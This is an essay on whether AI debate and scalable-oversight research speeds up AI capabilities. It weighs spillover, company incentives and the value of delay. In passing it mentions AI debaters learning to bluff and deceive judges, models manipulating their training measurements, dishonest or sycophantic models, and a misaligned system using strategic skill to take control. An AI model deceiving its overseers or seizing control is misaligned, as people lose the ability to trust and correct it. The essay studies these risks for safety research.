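In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends his work on RLHF partly by pointing to debate, which builds directly on it and which he thinks is a plausible way to align systems somewhat more capable than people. He recalls that Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 wanting to start with RLHF and then use debate to go beyond it. A rule against safety work that makes models more useful would have blocked RLHF and might have delayed debate.

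Christiano also argues that researchers learn from putting ideas into practice. If safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, they might avoid engineering altogether. They would then have little experience when they needed to make a complicated method work. Debate is such a method, since details like the length of a critique can determine whether the judge remains reliable.

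He doesn't think this justifies every improvement to RLHF. Researchers should be able to explain how their work addresses an important failure. By that standard, a debate study that raised a mathematics score without revealing anything new about the judge or the debaters would be hard to defend.

### Doubts about scalable oversight itself

Some researchers object to the goal of debate research as well as its side effects. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* discusses the AI chief executive, a common example used to justify scalable oversight. The author thinks nobody should build one, and that developers should instead aim for AI that does simpler work, which people feel able to judge without help from other AI systems, with broad agreement not to go further. On this view, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research", presumably because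 it would let developers train models for jobs they would otherwise have to leave to people.

Using a toy task or a small model doesn't resolve this objection, because even if a debate experiment has no spillover of its own, its success could help bring about AI systems whose work people can't check unaided.

One commenter replied that the danger comes from AI smart enough to run a company, whether or not anyone gives it the job. If developers kept building smarter models but trained them only on tasks with measurable results, the models would become very good at manipulating the measurements. The commenter preferred a norm against building such capable models. The author thought the two norms were compatible and that both would depend on people being worried enough about AI to coordinate.

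In a later addition, the author says that the argument for scalable oversight can be circular, and that this is a larger problem than advancing capabilities. People who rely on an AI assistant to check another system need to know the assistant is safe, and nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant.

Debate is partly designed so that the judge doesn't have to trust either debater, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But critics in training experiments have learned to bluff, so this incentive doesn't guarantee honesty. Finding out when the incentive works requires trained debaters, so this doubt is also a reason to run the experiments with more capability spillover.

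The author does see a use for scalable oversight as an extra filter. A developer would release a system only if people judged it safe both with and without AI assistance. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and after a debate accepts 90% and 20%. If the two judgments were independent, requiring both approvals would accept 72% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones. In practice the judge would often make the same mistake twice, so the share of wrong answers accepted would probably fall between 8% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but a team could measure the real rates by prompting models to debate, without training them.

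### Speeding up some capabilities on purpose

Other researchers want to accelerate certain capabilities for the sake of safety. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to be able to take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. They think the handover would be safer with less capable models, so they favour improving the skills that alignment research needs, such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

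Wei Dai makes a related suggestion that an AI system with better strategic judgment might recognise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that a misaligned system could use the same skill to take control.

Debate training could contribute to this kind of plan because it aims to improve answers that people can't easily check. Some supporters of scalable oversight are particularly interested in using it for philosophy, strategy and alignment research, so a better proposer is part of what they want.

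Critics of deliberate acceleration reply that a lack of skill may not be what holds back a handover, because people would also have to trust the AI system. Current models can still be dishonest or tell users what they want to hear. As models grow, they might get better at research anyway without becoming more trustworthy. This objection is weaker against debate than against training a model just to be better at philosophy, because debate is supposed to reward honesty too. However, the mathematics experiments mostly show improved accuracy, which a model could achieve without becoming more honest.

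### What only training can show

The scientific value a team loses by not training debaters depends on which benefit of debate it is looking for. The team can use prompted debates to test whether debate helps a judge, but it has to train debaters to find out whether debate makes the proposer more accurate.

Best-of-N can show the direction in which selection pushes the proposer, but it is still unclear how well it predicts the effects of training. A team could test this by ranking several debate formats with best-of-N, training models on the same formats, and comparing the rankings. If the rankings agreed, later teams could skip many training runs. A mismatch would mean that avoiding training loses more scientific value than it appears to.

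Model strength also matters, because an experiment on a model that is too weak can make a good method look useless. In the comments under his RLHF post, Christiano says he had expected debate and related methods to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about a factor of 100.

Christiano considers this mistake the strongest argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for better models and studied something else in the meantime. The argument for waiting is weaker now, because a team can cheaply train debaters on an open model and learn something without advancing frontier capabilities.

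Overly cautious experiments can also make people overconfident. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security. If a debate format succeeded only on tasks where the critic had no good way to deceive the judge, developers might still trust it on tasks where the critic has one. A team that limits its experiment this way should say which failures the experiment could not have found.

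### What AI companies would do anyway

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the claim that companies would train debaters anyway. Christiano uses a similar claim about RLHF to argue that his work added little to capabilities. A commenter under *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that safety researchers should leave the general problem alone, because once models are good enough, companies will have every reason to look for training methods that take them beyond human performance. The commenter would prefer safety researchers to work on oversight for particular human values, such as judging what is good for people's wellbeing.

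Both conclusions can follow, so a debate team can more usefully ask which parts of its study a company would be least likely to do.

Guest and colleagues expect companies to invest heavily in making AI useful and too little in reducing large-scale risks. Competition encourages companies to put their resources into getting ahead, and usefulness is easier to observe than risk. A company may also keep most of the profit from a system while other people bear much of the danger.

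If that is right, a company that adopted debate would probably work hard to keep the proposer accurate. It would have less reason to investigate a critic that deceived the judge, as long as the product kept improving. Experiments on when debaters deceive judges are therefore less likely to happen without safety researchers, and they offer less to someone who only wants better answers.

The evidence on what companies would do is poor, because they don't publish everything they try. Safety teams and companies also aren't clearly separate, since Kenton and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which could use the method before anyone published it.

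*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* recommends "extreme caution" about the argument that someone else will do the research anyway. The argument may hold for years, then stop holding once researchers' choices begin to affect what others consider acceptable. This could happen at different times for different kinds of research, so the argument might still hold for prompted debate after it has stopped holding for training a frontier model to persuade people.

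### The value of a few weeks

People who disagree strongly about safety research can still give similar estimates of how much it speeds up AI. The RLHF researcher in the Altman discussion guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even having 10% more people work directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and computing power is limited.

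If powerful AI were ten years away, 1% of that time would be about five weeks. That figure is for all safety research, and debate is only a small part of it, so an average debate study would bring powerful AI forward by hours at most.

A few studies can have much larger effects than the average, though. Guest and colleagues also expect incidental insights from alignment research to add little, since so many people are trying to improve capabilities directly. But they mention an exception in Hyena, a model architecture for handling longer texts. Poli and colleagues, who developed it, wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research.

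ChatGPT is the most disputed example. Christiano at first found a commenter's $10 billion estimate of its effect unreasonable, but became more comfortable with it when the commenter explained that total investment in AI might be $200–500 billion. He then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

These guesses are about the release of a product that owed only part of its success to RLHF. That release was also one of the most influential events in recent AI, so a typical debate paper should have far less effect. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a few weeks matter.

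Christiano gives reasons to think capability gains matter little. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so an extra week in the early years isn't worth much. A delay can also lead to faster progress later. If people underestimate AI for longer, they may react more abruptly when they discover what it can do.

Time is more valuable for work that better AI can't easily speed up. Governments need time to pass laws, and engineers need time to develop ways to verify how companies use computing power. Bringing powerful AI forward by a week takes a week away from all of these efforts.

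*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development considerably. It especially emphasises "building the brakes", which means giving people at least the option to slow down if the evidence becomes alarming. The argument is for coordinated restraint, and a debate team doesn't create that option by withholding its code. But a few weeks would be worth more if governments or companies were close to an agreement, so the right value of X may rise over time.

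Delaying publication might have a larger effect than avoiding an experiment. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* includes a dispute about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. One side claims that progress was drastically slower while only a few people knew about the technique, because companies began training models to use it once it became public. A commenter asked what justified "drastically".

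Chain-of-thought prompting is a useful comparison for debate researchers. It was easy to copy and worked on many tasks, so publishing it earlier could have noticeably sped up AI progress, though nobody can observe how fast progress would have been. Among debate methods, one that worked reliably on open-ended research would have the most potential to speed up progress.

### Alignment researchers and capabilities researchers

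Wells and colleagues say they aim to train models that are better at alignment research. Such a model might be just as useful for making AI more capable. Both kinds of research require good judgment about messy problems and involve questions whose answers nobody can check straight away.

Training models on skills that seemed narrow has improved their performance on other tasks before. Models trained on logic puzzles have improved on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. Telling a model to think step by step once looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it helped lead to reasoning models.

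Alignment research may depend more on philosophy than capabilities research does, much of which is engineering with measurable results. If so, a model that improved only at philosophy would help alignment more than capabilities. Sceptics doubt that anyone can improve a model's philosophy without improving its reasoning on messy questions in general. Even if someone could, others might use the same method to improve skills that matter more for capabilities.

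A team running debate experiments could test whether training can improve a model's judgment of alignment research without improving its machine learning engineering. The team would plant known flaws in some alignment research proposals and train the model through debate to tell the sound proposals from the flawed ones. Before and after training, it would test the model on new proposals and on machine learning engineering tasks. If the model improved only on the proposals, that would be evidence that a team can improve the first skill without the second. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones, so there would be some doubt about whether the result applies to ordinary research.

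Until someone has such evidence, a team should use the same assumptions to estimate the benefits and risks of its work. If it expects debate training to make AI much better at alignment research, it shouldn't dismiss the effect on capabilities research as negligible on the grounds that companies have already found all the easy improvements. It would need to explain why companies had missed this one, or why the skill wouldn't transfer to capabilities research.

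A model equally good at alignment and capabilities research could still change the balance between them. If a developer used most copies of the model for alignment research, safety might advance faster than capabilities, but commercial pressure would push the developer to do the opposite. The debate experiment can't show which will advance faster, because that depends on decisions the developer makes afterwards.

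### How often debate researchers discuss spillover

Debate researchers rarely discuss capability spillover in public. The main studies of 2025 and 2026 don't appear to cite it as a reason for any design choice, even though several used methods that would limit it. Arcadia Alignment comes closest by considering whether companies would train models with methods like debate even without its help.

The clearest statements on spillover come from related fields and are several years old. Daniels-Koch and Freedman filled in the X-risk sheet for their RLHF study in 2022, and Fluri and colleagues removed capability ideas from their paper on consistency checks in 2023. In 2026, leaders of AI companies called for slower progress, but debate researchers don't appear to have published their own views on spillover in response.

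Readers can't tell why debate researchers haven't discussed capability gains in their papers. Some may think the gains are too small to mention, which would be reasonable for a prompted debate about a short story. Others may have discussed the risk privately, or not considered it at all. Nobody has published an estimate of the gains that readers could check.

Some precautions would barely reduce an experiment's scientific value. Guest and colleagues recommend that alignment projects explain in detail how they reduce risk and let outside experts criticise the explanation. They are more hesitant about sharing findings only with people who work on safeguards, because this makes the findings harder to check and build on. They expect it will often be the wrong choice. Without changing its experiment, a debate team could publish a short estimate of its spillover and decide before training what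 it would do with a dangerous result.
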